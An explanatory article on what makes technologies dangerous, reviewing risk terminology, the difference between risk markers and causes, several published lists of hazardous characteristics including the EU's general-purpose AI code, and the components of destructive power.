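# Technology risk factors: what makes a fast-changing technology dangerous

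## Hazard, risk and risk factors

Technology risk factors are characteristics that make a technology more likely to cause large-scale harm, or make that harm worse. Most technologies have done far more good than damage. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter for the UK government's chief scientific adviser, points out that over the previous 150 years average British income rose more than sevenfold in real terms and life expectancy doubled from about 40 to 80, even with the accidents that happened along the way. A few technologies seem different. Nuclear weapons, for example, could kill a large share of the world's population. Researchers who study technological risk want to know what makes such technologies more dangerous than others, and whether anyone could identify them before they cause harm.

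They borrow much of their vocabulary from engineering safety and public health, where several everyday words have narrower meanings.

### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk

A hazard is something with the potential to cause harm, such as a fast-moving car. Exposure is the extent to which people or property are within the hazard's reach, so a cyclist on a busy road is more exposed than someone asleep at home. Vulnerability is how susceptible they are to damage when the hazard reaches them. In a crash, a passenger without a seatbelt will probably be hurt more badly than one wearing a seatbelt. Risk combines the possible harms from a hazard with the likelihood of each.

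Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, put the terms into an equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation notional. "Hazard" covers both how severe and how common the danger is, and the multiplication sign means only that the terms interact. The equation is useful mainly because it separates the ways someone could reduce the risk. A driver can slow down (less hazard), take a safer road (less exposure) or put on a seatbelt (less vulnerability). Another version divides the whole by the ability to cope, which for a car crash would include an ambulance and a nearby hospital. If a catastrophe left nobody able to recover, the divisor would be zero and the risk infinite. This result follows from how the formula is written and is not evidence about how probable such a catastrophe is.

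Two places can face the same hazard but different risks. *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989), compares two areas that suffer equally severe hurricanes, one every 200 years and the other every 20. The hazard is the same, but the risk is ten times higher in the second area. The chapter also warns against reducing risk to a single number. A road with hundreds of minor collisions a year and a road with one terrible coach crash a decade might have the same average yearly losses, yet people could reasonably care more about one than the other. This problem is much larger for technologies whose worst outcomes are very rare and very bad.

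Different fields define "vulnerability" differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for a weakness that a malicious actor could exploit. *Understanding disaster risk*, a PreventionWeb guide on a United Nations website, includes any physical, social, economic or environmental condition that makes people more susceptible to a hazard. The broader definition suits technology better because accidents can happen without an attacker.

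### Causes of harm and signs of harm

A risk factor is a characteristic that makes harm more likely or more severe, other things being equal. Speed and worn tyres are risk factors for car crashes. Other things are not always equal, so a fast car on an empty test track may endanger fewer people than a slow one outside a school.

In medicine, where the term "risk factor" is most established, researchers use it for both predictors and causes of a disease. *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"* (Schooling and Jones, 2018) separates the two. Smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, so yellow fingers predict lung cancer, but cleaning them doesn't prevent it. Similarly, a high car insurance premium may well predict a crash, but lowering the premium won't prevent one.

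Mistaking a predictor for a cause has been expensive. High-density lipoprotein cholesterol predicts heart disease, and for decades researchers assumed that it was worth targeting. According to Schooling and Jones, it took more than 35 years of investment, including the failure of an entire class of drugs, to identify it as a predictor without a causal role. *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* (Petroaie, Cosovanu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each standard deviation increase in C-reactive protein, a substance in the blood, is associated with about a 33% higher risk of coronary heart disease. If the protein caused the disease, people whose genes raise their level of it should have a higher risk, but they show no extra risk (risk ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.13).

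Petroaie and colleagues therefore call something that only predicts an outcome a "risk marker" and reserve "risk factor" for something on the causal path. Many researchers are less careful. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* (Reinhammar and Waernbaum, 2025) reviewed 66 observational studies from three families of medical journals and found that 59 used the term "risk factor", often mixing predictive and causal aims. Only three included a diagram of the assumed causal relationships.

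A sign of risk can be useful even if it doesn't cause the harm. C-reactive protein helps doctors find people who would benefit from statins, and an insurer can price a policy without knowing why some drivers crash. Similarly, a sign might be enough to warn a government that a technology deserves attention, but a government that wants to reduce the harm needs a cause it can act on. Heavy military spending on a line of research could be a sign, if generals fund the research because it is already powerful, or a cause, if their funding makes it powerful.

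Signs can also stop predicting harm when conditions change. Google Flu Trends estimated influenza from internet searches, but its estimates became inaccurate. Schooling and Jones suggest that the relation between searches and illness may have drifted. A pattern that held for past technologies could fail for a new one in the same way. A cause, meanwhile, can be hard to detect when everyone shares it. If every driver sped, speed would not distinguish those who crashed from those who didn't. Similarly, if every modern technology develops quickly, comparing modern technologies will reveal little about the effect of speed. Nobody can run a randomised trial on inventions either, so arguments that a characteristic causes harm have to rest on a plausible mechanism and a small number of historical cases.

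### Technology, development and setting

People who call a technology dangerous may mean the technology itself, how people are developing it, or the setting it enters. A car's weight and top speed are characteristics of the technology. If manufacturers released new models faster than anyone could crash-test them, that would be a characteristic of development. A speed limit that the police never enforce is a characteristic of the setting, and it raises the risk from every car without changing the cars themselves.

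The same division applies to larger hazards. A pathogen copies itself and can evolve as it spreads, and no change in the law will stop that. The six years between Albert Einstein's warning letter to President Roosevelt and the bombing of Hiroshima describe the speed of one project. Weak regulation is part of the setting. Hendrycks and Mazeika make a related distinction between inherent hazards, such as the dangerous materials in a chemical plant, and systemic ones, such as a poor safety culture among the people who run it.

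Confusing dangers that come from a technology with dangers that come from its setting leads to mistakes about remedies. Better institutions could remove a danger that comes from the setting without changing the technology. If the danger comes from the technology itself, institutions can only limit who gets hold of it or what happens afterwards. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes the setting in his definition of a dangerous invention, which is one that would devastate a world with limited policing, weak global governance and a wide range of human motives.

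Real cases don't always divide neatly between setting and physics. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom attributes partly to treaties and efforts against proliferation. The materials are also scarce and hard to produce. We can't tell how much each of these contributed from the small number of nuclear states, so that number is an unreliable guide to what would happen with a weapon that needed no rare material.

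### Emerging and dual-use technologies

Much of the worry is about emerging technologies: new and fast-growing ones whose effects may be large but are still uncertain. A standard definition comes from Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?* They searched publication titles for the phrase and its variants, found 2,201 publications, cut these to 501 in the social sciences, and ended up with a core of 12 studies that offered a definition. From those they drew five attributes:

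- radical novelty
- relatively fast growth
- coherence, meaning that the technology has acquired an identity of its own and keeps it
- prominent impact
- uncertainty and ambiguity

The 12 studies agreed less than the list implies. Nine included impact and seven included uncertainty, but only three mentioned growth and two novelty.

Whether a technology is new depends on the field in which it is used. Wireless communication began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves. It was later used to communicate with lighthouses that telegraph wires could not reach, then to carry voices, and then data. Each time, it was radically new to the field it entered. An old technology can presumably create a new hazard in the same way, by entering a new field.

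Uncertainty and ambiguity matter most here. Under uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but struggle to assign probabilities to them. Under ambiguity, the list is incomplete, partly because different groups want different things from the technology. A full statement of risk needs both the harms and their likelihoods, so nobody can give one for a technology that is still emerging. Rotolo and colleagues expect this knowledge to improve once the technology's growth levels off and its novelty fades. By then, the technology has also had time to become established.

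The definition doesn't mention harm, and Rotolo and colleagues count smartphones as an example. So the presence of fast growth or uncertainty can't distinguish dangerous emerging technologies from harmless ones, although the degree of either might.

A dual-use technology is one whose knowledge or equipment can be used for both good and harm. A much-disputed example is influenza research in which scientists modified the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. As Beckstead and Ord describe the dispute, supporters say that such experiments help with vaccines and with surveillance for dangerous natural strains. Critics reply that the work adds little to vaccine development, and that long delays between collecting and sequencing natural samples limit its value for surveillance. They also argue that results from one strain may not apply to another, because a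 mutation's effect depends on the other genes around it. If the critics are right, the experiments are dangerous and have little benefit.

A technology can cause harm through misuse, but also when everyone involved means well. For example, spraying sulphate aerosols into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet could cause drought or damage the ozone layer.

### Global catastrophe

A global catastrophe is harm on a worldwide scale. One benchmark is what Bostrom calls civilisational devastation, which is any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP (total economic output) that lasts for more than a decade. Today 15% of the population would be roughly 1.2 billion people. Bostrom calculates that this is more than double the share of the world's population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. During the Great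 Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

Bostrom deliberately set this threshold below extinction because he thought harm well short of the end of humanity would be bad enough to justify drastic precautions. Beckstead and Ord define the stricter term, "existential risk", as a risk that threatens humanity's premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential.

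The wars and the influenza pandemic of the twentieth century all fall short of Bostrom's benchmark, and industrial accidents fall even further short. Anyone who tests ideas about catastrophic technology against the historical record therefore has to rely mostly on smaller harms and assume that the factors that made them worse would also matter at the larger scale.

### Five concerns from 2014

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), an Oxford policy brief by Nick Beckstead and six co-authors, asked what set a handful of technologies apart. Its cases were synthetic biology (the design and construction of biological systems), geoengineering (deliberate alteration of the climate), distributed manufacturing (production without central factories, as with 3D printers) and artificial general intelligence, which then existed only in very primitive forms. The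 brief lists five concerns:

- The technologies could cause loss of life on a massive scale, in the hundreds of millions or billions, and some could threaten human survival.
- They may be much harder to control than nuclear weapons, so that small states or even non-state groups could cause major global problems.
- Their development may be unexpectedly rapid and catch governments off guard.
- Historical frequencies cannot show how probable the harms are, which leaves some speculation in any estimate.
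- Society cannot rely on experience, or on trial and error, to learn how to handle them.

Not all of these are risk factors. The lack of historical frequencies is a gap in knowledge, and an unknown probability may turn out to be low. The brief's estimate of expected loss depends heavily on one such probability. Beckstead and colleagues took a gross world product of $70 trillion a year, discounted the future at 3%, and valued all future economic activity at more than $2,000 trillion. They then assumed a 10% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over a century, and a loss of one tenth of that value, which gives an expected loss of at least $200 billion a year. But the 10% came from a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global risks, and if the true figure were 0.1%, the expected loss would be a hundred times smaller.

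Close calls don't settle how high the risk was either. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on a set of near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than a 50% chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war. He also notes that the security scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the probability of nuclear war was very low throughout.

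Being unable to learn by trial and error is more plausibly a risk factor, because it removes a way of making things safer. Engineers could learn from car crashes because each one killed only a few people, and everyone else could redesign the car or the road. A catastrophe that killed a billion people would leave no chance, or at best a very poor one, to try again. Engineers might still learn from smaller accidents with the same technology, if those happen first and resemble the large one.

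Later sections examine six characteristics. The power to cause harm matches the brief's concern about loss of life, and the number of people who can use that power matches its concern about control. Unpredictable breakthroughs and speed of change both fall under rapid development. Interaction effects help to explain why past frequencies and trial and error may be poor guides. Incentives are not among the five, and the brief mentions them only when explaining why markets and governments neglect such risks.

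## Published lists of dangerous characteristics

Researchers had been listing the characteristics of dangerous technologies for decades before the Oxford brief appeared in 2014. Six well-known lists, published between 1978 and 2025, were written for different purposes. One team wanted to explain why people fear some technologies much more than others, while another wanted to help the US government decide which laboratory techniques to regulate first. Many of the differences between the lists come from these purposes rather than from disagreement about what is dangerous.

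### Beyond the death toll

A single figure for risk can hide differences between hazards, such as whether the victims die all at once or decades after exposure. To keep such differences visible, Hohenemser, Kates and Slovic (1983), in *The nature of technological hazard*, scored technological hazards on physical, biological and social descriptors. They called the resulting profile of each hazard its "hazardousness".

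Robert Kates later summarised the group's results in a chapter called *Managing Technological Hazards*. It gives five characteristics that distinguish extremely hazardous technologies, with an example of each:

- intentional design to kill living things (chemical pesticides)
- materials that do their harm late and stay potent for a long time (asbestos)
- the potential for catastrophe (jumbo jets)
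- a persistent capacity to do harm almost everywhere (motor vehicles)
- a capacity, not yet quantified, for damage on a global scale (acid rain)

A technology can be extreme on one dangerous characteristic and ordinary on the others. Cars, for example, kill people constantly and all over the world, but rarely more than a few at once. So technologies can't all be ranked on a single scale from safest to most dangerous.

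All five examples were already in use. The characteristics are harder to apply to a new technology, because its harms may not be known yet. Nobody could have scored asbestos for delayed harm before learning that it caused disease. Kates also pointed out that a very hazardous technology may not be surprising, since anyone can guess that a pesticide might be poisonous. He suggested that surprises come from other sources, such as complicated systems with tightly coupled parts, or insects that evolve resistance to a pesticide.

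Hohenemser and colleagues proposed their profile as an orderly way to decide which hazards to manage first. In pilot experiments, it also seemed to capture much of what worried ordinary people. That is encouraging if the profile is meant to reflect public concern, but the public could be worried about the wrong things.

### Perceived danger

Paul Slovic, one of the three authors, had already spent years studying how people judge risk. In 1978, he and colleagues published a study in which members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands judged 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations and nuclear power. *Rating the Risks*, another paper by Slovic's team, compared League members' ratings with those of students, Active Club members and experts. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others in proportion, so an item that seemed twice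 as risky got a 20.

League members and students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while the experts thought it much less risky. The team then compared the ratings with technical estimates of annual deaths, which existed for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to take "risk" to mean yearly deaths. Lay people's ratings correlated only moderately with the estimates.

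Part of the gap came from what people imagined a bad year would look like. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, the technical assessment that Slovic's team used for comparison, had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. It gave odds of about two million to one against such an accident in a year with 100 reactors running. (The word "prompt" matters here, because it leaves out people who would die of cancer years later.)

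The participants also rated each item on nine scales: whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death comes immediately or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, whether skill or care can prevent harm, whether the risk is new, whether it kills many people at once, whether people dread it, and whether a mishap would be fatal. They rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale.

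Many of the ratings rose and fell together. For example, people tended to see voluntary risks as familiar and controllable. The team used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions underlying many correlated measurements, and found two. People think of "dread" risks as catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level. "Unknown" risks are new and poorly understood, with delayed effects. Ratings of dread and lethality, together with people's own guesses about deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the risk judgements of League members and students almost perfectly. None of the nine scales was related to the experts' judgements.

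Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with as few changes as possible. They recruited 83 people online in August 2013 and kept 75 after removing those who clearly hadn't read the instructions. The order of perceived risk had barely changed in 35 years, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two studies (1 would mean an identical order). Handguns, nuclear power and smoking were near the top, and food colouring was near the bottom. Dread and uncertainty still explained the pattern, although dread had more influence than before.

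The 2013 study did not reproduce the 1978 finding that people wanted larger reductions in the risks they thought were greatest. The correlations in 1978 were 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. In 2013 they were 0.25 and 0.19, and neither was statistically significant. Handguns had the highest perceived risk of all 30 items, yet participants on average considered that risk roughly acceptable. The Oregon group was probably more uniform than the online sample, so the change may be due to differences between the participants as well as the passage of time. Either way, how risky people think something is doesn't show how much they want done about it.

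Perceived danger can differ from actual danger for two reasons. The first is that people get the facts wrong, often because some harms are more memorable than others. Between the two studies, skiing moved 1.44 points towards the "kills many at once" end of a seven-point scale. Fox-Glassman and Weber suspect this was partly because of heavily reported avalanches, including one that killed five people and another that killed three. People can also fear familiar, dull hazards too little. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* contrasts West Nile virus, which frightened people in some areas because it was new and uncertain, with particulate air pollution, which causes little fear compared with the risk scientists attribute to it.

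The second reason is that people mean different things by "risk", and here the experts' meaning is not obviously better. Nuclear weapons have killed nobody in war since 1945, so they would count as safer than bicycles if risk were measured by yearly deaths. Lay people who worry about the worst year are considering a danger that this measure omits, even if they greatly overestimate how bad that year would be.

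People's dread of a technology is at most a sign that it is dangerous, but one of the things they dread, its capacity to kill many people at once, could be a cause of the danger.

Studies of very different populations have found the same two dimensions, dread and unknown risk, but the scales that belong to each one vary. *Rating the Risks* and its successors mostly grouped delayed harm with unknown risk. *Perception of Occupational and Environmental Risks and Hazards among Mineworkers*, a 2022 study of 360 people in Jordan and Egypt, also found both dimensions but grouped the scale for immediate or delayed harm with dread. "Dread" and "unknown" are therefore labels for how a particular group sees a particular set of hazards, not fixed properties of a technology.

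### Sorting risks into classes

Klinke and Renn (1999), in *Prometheus Unbound*, wanted regulators to take both scientific assessment and public perception into account. They built on work that they had done for the German government's advisory council on global environmental change. Their eight criteria are:

- extent of damage: how much harm the hazard could do
- probability of occurrence: how likely that harm is
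- incertitude: what remains unknown after experts have estimated the probabilities
- ubiquity: how widely the damage would spread geographically
- persistency: how long the damage would last
- reversibility: whether anyone could restore things to how they were
- delay effect: how much time passes between the trigger and the damage
- potential of mobilisation: how far the risk violates people's interests or values and so provokes conflict, especially if they think others get the benefits

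Some of these characteristics sound alike, but one can be present without the other. For example, pollution that would stay in a river for decades if nobody acted is persistent, but it is still reversible if the river can be cleaned.

Even if each criterion could only be high or low, there would be 256 combinations. Klinke and Renn argued that many of these rarely or never occur, and they defined six classes named after figures in Greek myth. Damocles, for example, had to eat dinner under a sword hanging by a thread, and Cassandra made correct prophecies that nobody believed.

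| Class | Probability | Damage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Low | High | Large chemical plants |
| Cyclops | Uncertain | High | Nuclear early-warning systems |
| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | Some uses of genetic engineering |
| Pandora's box | Uncertain | Uncertain, but widespread and persistent | Persistent organic pollutants |
| Cassandra | High | High, after a long delay | Fossil fuels, through climate change |
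| Medusa | Low | Low, but with strong public opposition | Sources of electromagnetic fields |

The classes exist to help governments choose a response. For Damocles and Cyclops, Klinke and Renn recommend strategies based on scientific assessment. They recommend precaution for Pythia and Pandora's box, where the assessments are too uncertain to rely on. They recommend public discussion for Cassandra, because people aren't worried enough, and for Medusa, because experts think people are too worried.

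Three of the classes, Cyclops, Pythia and Pandora's box, depend partly on what scientists don't know, so new research could move a hazard to another class even if the hazard is no more or less dangerous than before. The classes also fit particular harms better than whole technologies. Klinke and Renn put the possibility of sudden, self-reinforcing warming under Pythia and gradual climate change under Cassandra, although the same emissions cause both. Genetic engineering would need to be divided too, since bacteria that make insulin in a sealed vat pose very different risks from a modified organism released into the wild.

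Klinke and Renn also state that the more damage a technological risk could cause, the less probable it is. That seems plausible for dams and chemical plants, because engineers and regulators work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. But it would be unwise to assume the same of weapons, or of technologies too new to have safeguards.

### Conditions that produce new risks

Most of the criteria above describe the harm itself, but *The Emergence of Risks* (2010), a report by the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), is about where harm comes from. The IRGC, a Geneva organisation that advises governments and businesses, asked experts in risk analysis what new risks tend to have in common. The experts chose twelve "contributing factors", based on published research and their own experience. The factors are not specific to technology, and one of the council's examples is the rise in obesity.

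Two of the factors concern how systems behave. Systems lose their safety margins when their parts become more connected and work faster, with less slack to absorb a disturbance. Positive feedback amplifies a change in a system. For example, rumours about a bank can lead customers to withdraw their money, which weakens the bank and makes the rumours more convincing.

Four more are problems with information. There may be scientific unknowns. Harm may appear so late that it is hard to detect or falls outside the period managers care about. Officials may communicate badly. Some people may know about a risk while others don't, which the council calls an information asymmetry.

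Another three come from what people want: perverse incentives, malicious motives, and conflicts about interests, values and science. The last three are social change, technological advances, and differences in how susceptible people are to harm. The council thinks technological advances become a problem when nobody does the right research before a product is released or monitors its effects afterwards. It adds that overly strict rules can hold back useful innovation.

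IRGC did not rank the factors, because it thought their importance would depend on the situation. Several can also reduce risk. Information asymmetries often create mistrust, for example, but the world is presumably safer if few people know how to make a particular toxin. Social change can also increase or reduce harm. This makes the list a poor tool for comparing two technologies, because "social dynamics" would apply to both, and someone would still have to work out whether it raised or lowered the risk of each. The list is more useful as a checklist for a manager who already has a technology in mind. IRGC was not trying to predict specific risks.

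The factors also help explain why competent people overlook a risk. A factory manager whose bonus depends on this year's output has a reason to ignore harm that will appear in 20 years, even if the science is clear.

### Scoring the potential for misuse

Jonathan Tucker, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, wanted to give governments a method for setting priorities. He edited *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), in which specialists assessed 14 emerging technologies in biology and chemistry under the same headings. The book also includes two historical cases.

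The contributors rated each technology as high, medium or low on two sets of measures. Four measures deal with the risk of misuse:

- how accessible the technology is
- how easy it is to misuse
- how much harm misuse could do
- how soon misuse could happen

The other five deal with governability, meaning how well laws, professional codes and informal measures could control the technology. They are the technology's maturity, the number of scientific disciplines it combines, whether it is mainly equipment or information, how quickly it is advancing, and how far it has spread internationally.

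Only chemical microprocessing devices scored high on both risk of misuse and governability. These are miniature reactors that pass fine streams of chemicals through tiny chambers. They give manufacturers precise control and fewer unwanted by-products. They could also let someone make useful quantities of a chemical weapon in a very small space, without the signs that remote sensors detect. Tucker and Kirk Bansak, his co-author on the final chapter, made them the top priority for government action. Five technologies with a mix of high and medium scores came next, including the synthesis of viral genomes and the development of psychoactive drugs.

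This list ranks technologies by their priority for government action, which is sensible for a government with limited time, but the first one is not necessarily the most dangerous. A technology that was very easy to misuse but almost impossible to govern would rank lower, because governments could achieve less by acting on it.

Michael Moodie, in the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, admired the book's rigour but doubted some of the scoring. He wrote that the ratings had to be subjective because the measures don't allow objective standards. He had more confidence in them because the contributors had discussed their ratings with one another, but he still wondered whether another group with equal expertise would have reached the same conclusions. This matters because Tucker and Bansak wanted a new body, perhaps within the Executive Office of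 the President, to set policy priorities using the method, and a different panel could have directed money and regulation to different technologies. One way to test this would be to have two panels score the same technologies separately and compare the results.

Moodie also objected that the method presumes that some people will want to do harm. Tucker had left intent out because he thought that scoring it would require speculation about human motives that the evidence could not support, particularly for non-state groups. Moodie replied that intent is hard to judge but too important to leave out. He pointed to the book's chapter on V-agents, a family of nerve agents, in which an insecticide became a weapon only because people in government and industry worked to make it one.

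Tucker's choice is easier to defend if the question is about the technology alone. Crash testers assume that the car will crash because they want to know what happens to the passengers. That assumption would mislead an insurer, who needs to know how often crashes happen. Likewise, if some technologies attract many more malicious users than others, a method that assumes equal malice will rank them wrongly.

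A single score can also conceal differences between users. In a 2013 review of *Innovation, Dual use, and Security*, Robert Sprinkle summarised the contributors' typical view that these technologies were far beyond a terrorist group without help from a state or corporation, but that an advanced state might succeed over time. "Ease of misuse" would presumably be low for the terrorist group and higher for the state. Sprinkle also noticed a problem with the division between equipment and information. One contributor protested that DNA is both, since it is a physical substance that encodes information. The book is about malice, so it has little on laboratory accidents and barely mentions environmental damage. A technology that was dangerous mainly through accidents could therefore get a reassuring score.

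### Systemic risk in the EU's code for AI

The most recent of the six lists comes from *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), a voluntary code that independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. Companies that sign the code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, can use it to show that they are meeting their legal obligations. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

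That chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), takes three "essential characteristics" of systemic risk from the AI Act. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain (the businesses that build on a model and the people who use it). The chapter then adds six "contributing characteristics":

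- Capability-dependent: the risk increases as models become more capable, or may appear only in the most capable ones.
- Reach-dependent: the risk increases with the model's reach.
- High velocity: the risk can materialise quickly, possibly faster than anyone can respond.
- Compounding or cascading: the risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- Difficult or impossible to reverse: the changes are permanent, or would take extraordinary effort, resources or time to put right.
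- Asymmetric impact: a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

Companies are supposed to consider these characteristics when they identify a model's systemic risks. Four risks are already on every company's list: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. So the characteristics probably matter most when a company decides whether to add a fifth risk.

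The chapter provides no scale for scoring the characteristics and no rule about how many a risk should have. Two companies could disagree about whether the same risk is "high velocity" and both be following the code. The essential characteristics are stricter, but one of them depends on the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under a literal reading, a model could stop qualifying because a competitor released a better one, even though the older model would be just as capable of causing harm as before.

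A separate part of the chapter lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk. Some are abilities of the model, such as evading human oversight, and others are tendencies, such as producing false information. The rest concern how people release and use the model, and include the number of users and the offence-defence balance (how hard it is to do harm compared with preventing or limiting it). The chapter separates the causes of a risk from its characteristics more clearly than most older lists do.

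Other classifications of the dangers of AI also depend on subjective judgement, a problem Moodie found in Tucker's scores. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviewed several and concluded that their coverage and categories "seem to be fairly subjective". One scheme divides the risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Another divides them into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Both have a category for deliberate misuse, but their other categories overlap only in part, and there is no objective test of which division is correct.

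### Where the lists overlap

The potential for large-scale harm appears in five of the six lists. It is missing only from IRGC's, which covers the origins of risks and not their size. Delayed harm appears in four. The lists are not independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Slovic worked on both of the first two, and Klinke and Renn took several of their criteria from research on risk perception. Later lists may therefore have repeated any omissions in the early research.

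The lists also use similar terms for different things. Tucker's "rate of advance" is how fast a technology improves, while the EU's "high velocity" is how fast harm arrives. A technology that improves slowly could still cause a sudden disaster. Only IRGC's list has an entry for incentives, and none of the six lists has a separate entry for unpredictable breakthroughs.

In the table, "yes" means that a list includes the characteristic, even if in different words. The first list column uses the five characteristics that Kates summarised, and the last combines the EU's essential and contributing characteristics.

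| Characteristic | Hohenemser and colleagues | *Rating the Risks* | Klinke and Renn | IRGC | Tucker | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In several lists** | | | | | | |
| Large-scale harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Delay before harm appears | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Poor knowledge of the risk | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Widespread harm | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
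| Lasting or irreversible harm | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Public dread or conflict | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Newness or immaturity | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Deliberate misuse | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Technological advance | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Wide access or use | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Feedback or chain reactions | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| **In one list only** | | | | | | |
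| Design to kill living things | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Involuntary or uncontrollable exposure | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Probability of harm | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Perverse incentives | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Loss of safety margins | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Social change | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Differences in susceptibility | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Poor communication or unevenly shared information | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
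| Equipment or information; number of disciplines | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Sudden arrival of harm | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Dependence on capability | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Great harm from a few actors or events | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

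## Power to cause harm

A technology can't cause a catastrophe unless it can do a great deal of damage, so destructive power is the most obvious risk factor. One technology can be more powerful than another in several ways, including how long its harm lasts and how far it spreads. Radioactive waste stays dangerous for an extremely long time but mostly remains where people put it, while a new flu virus can reach every country within months and then fade away.

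### Five parts of destructive power

Harm per use is the damage that a single bomb, accident or release can do. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the first atomic bombs were about a thousand times as destructive as other weapons, and hydrogen bombs were about a thousand times as destructive again. The Hiroshima bomb released roughly as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT, and the largest American hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, released roughly as much as 15 million tonnes. The increase in damage is smaller than these figures, because the radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy. A bomb with 1,000 times the energy flattens about 100 times the area.

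Harm per use also differs from total harm. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed a similar number of people to the Hiroshima bomb, but it took nearly 300 aircraft instead of one. It still matters whether harm comes all at once. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, point out that a 10-metre fall injures someone more than ten times as badly as a 1-metre fall. They argue that large shocks must do disproportionate harm to anything fragile that still exists, because otherwise constant small shocks would already have destroyed it. A country can absorb thousands of separate house fires a year because there are always neighbours, firefighters and hospitals to help. If as many houses burned in one city on one night, the hospitals might burn too.

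Geographic reach, persistence and reversibility match three of Klinke and Renn's criteria. Oceans, deserts and mountains used to limit the reach of many disasters, but people now carry diseases and invasive species across them. Some technologies are designed to affect the whole world. In a case study published with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh observe that a country that cools the planet with sulphate aerosols exposes everyone to the same risk. There is no other planet to compare with, and countries that object can't opt out.

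Persistence can be extreme: some nuclear waste stays toxic for hundreds of thousands of years.

When something harmful can spread by itself, the size of the initial release matters much less. A bomb can't release more energy than it contains, but one infected person can start a pandemic. Natural pathogens have a limit, because a strain that kills its hosts too quickly has less chance to infect others. Beckstead and Ord worry that engineering could remove this limit. They cite Australian researchers who modified mousepox in 2001 and accidentally produced a virus that killed 60% of mice, even ones that were immune to the original. The influenza experiments on ferrets changed how easily a virus spread, while the mousepox experiment changed how often it killed, so the two properties can vary separately.

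Damage may be reversible even if its source spreads by itself. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people, but vaccinators eradicated it by 1980, partly because it infects only humans. Conversely, a short-lived substance could commit people to using it for a long time. Sulphate aerosols sprayed to cool the planet fall out of the air within a couple of years, but if a country suddenly stopped spraying them, the warming they had been offsetting could arrive very quickly.

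| Hazard | Harm per use | Reach | Persistence | Spreads by itself | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | Very high | A city, plus areas under fallout | Weeks to decades | No | Survivors can rebuild |
| Leak of nuclear waste | Usually low | Local | Up to hundreds of thousands of years | No, though water can carry it | Partly, by cleaning up |
| Sulphate aerosols | Uncertain | Global | A year or two | No | Yes, but stopping suddenly is dangerous |
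| Smallpox | One case can start an epidemic | Global | Thousands of years, until eradication | Yes | Yes, after a huge effort |

None of these hazards scores badly in every column. One that did would be much worse than any of them, because its dangerous properties would reinforce one another. For example, a persistent organism has more time to spread, and the further it spreads, the harder it is to remove.

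### Expected harm and worst cases

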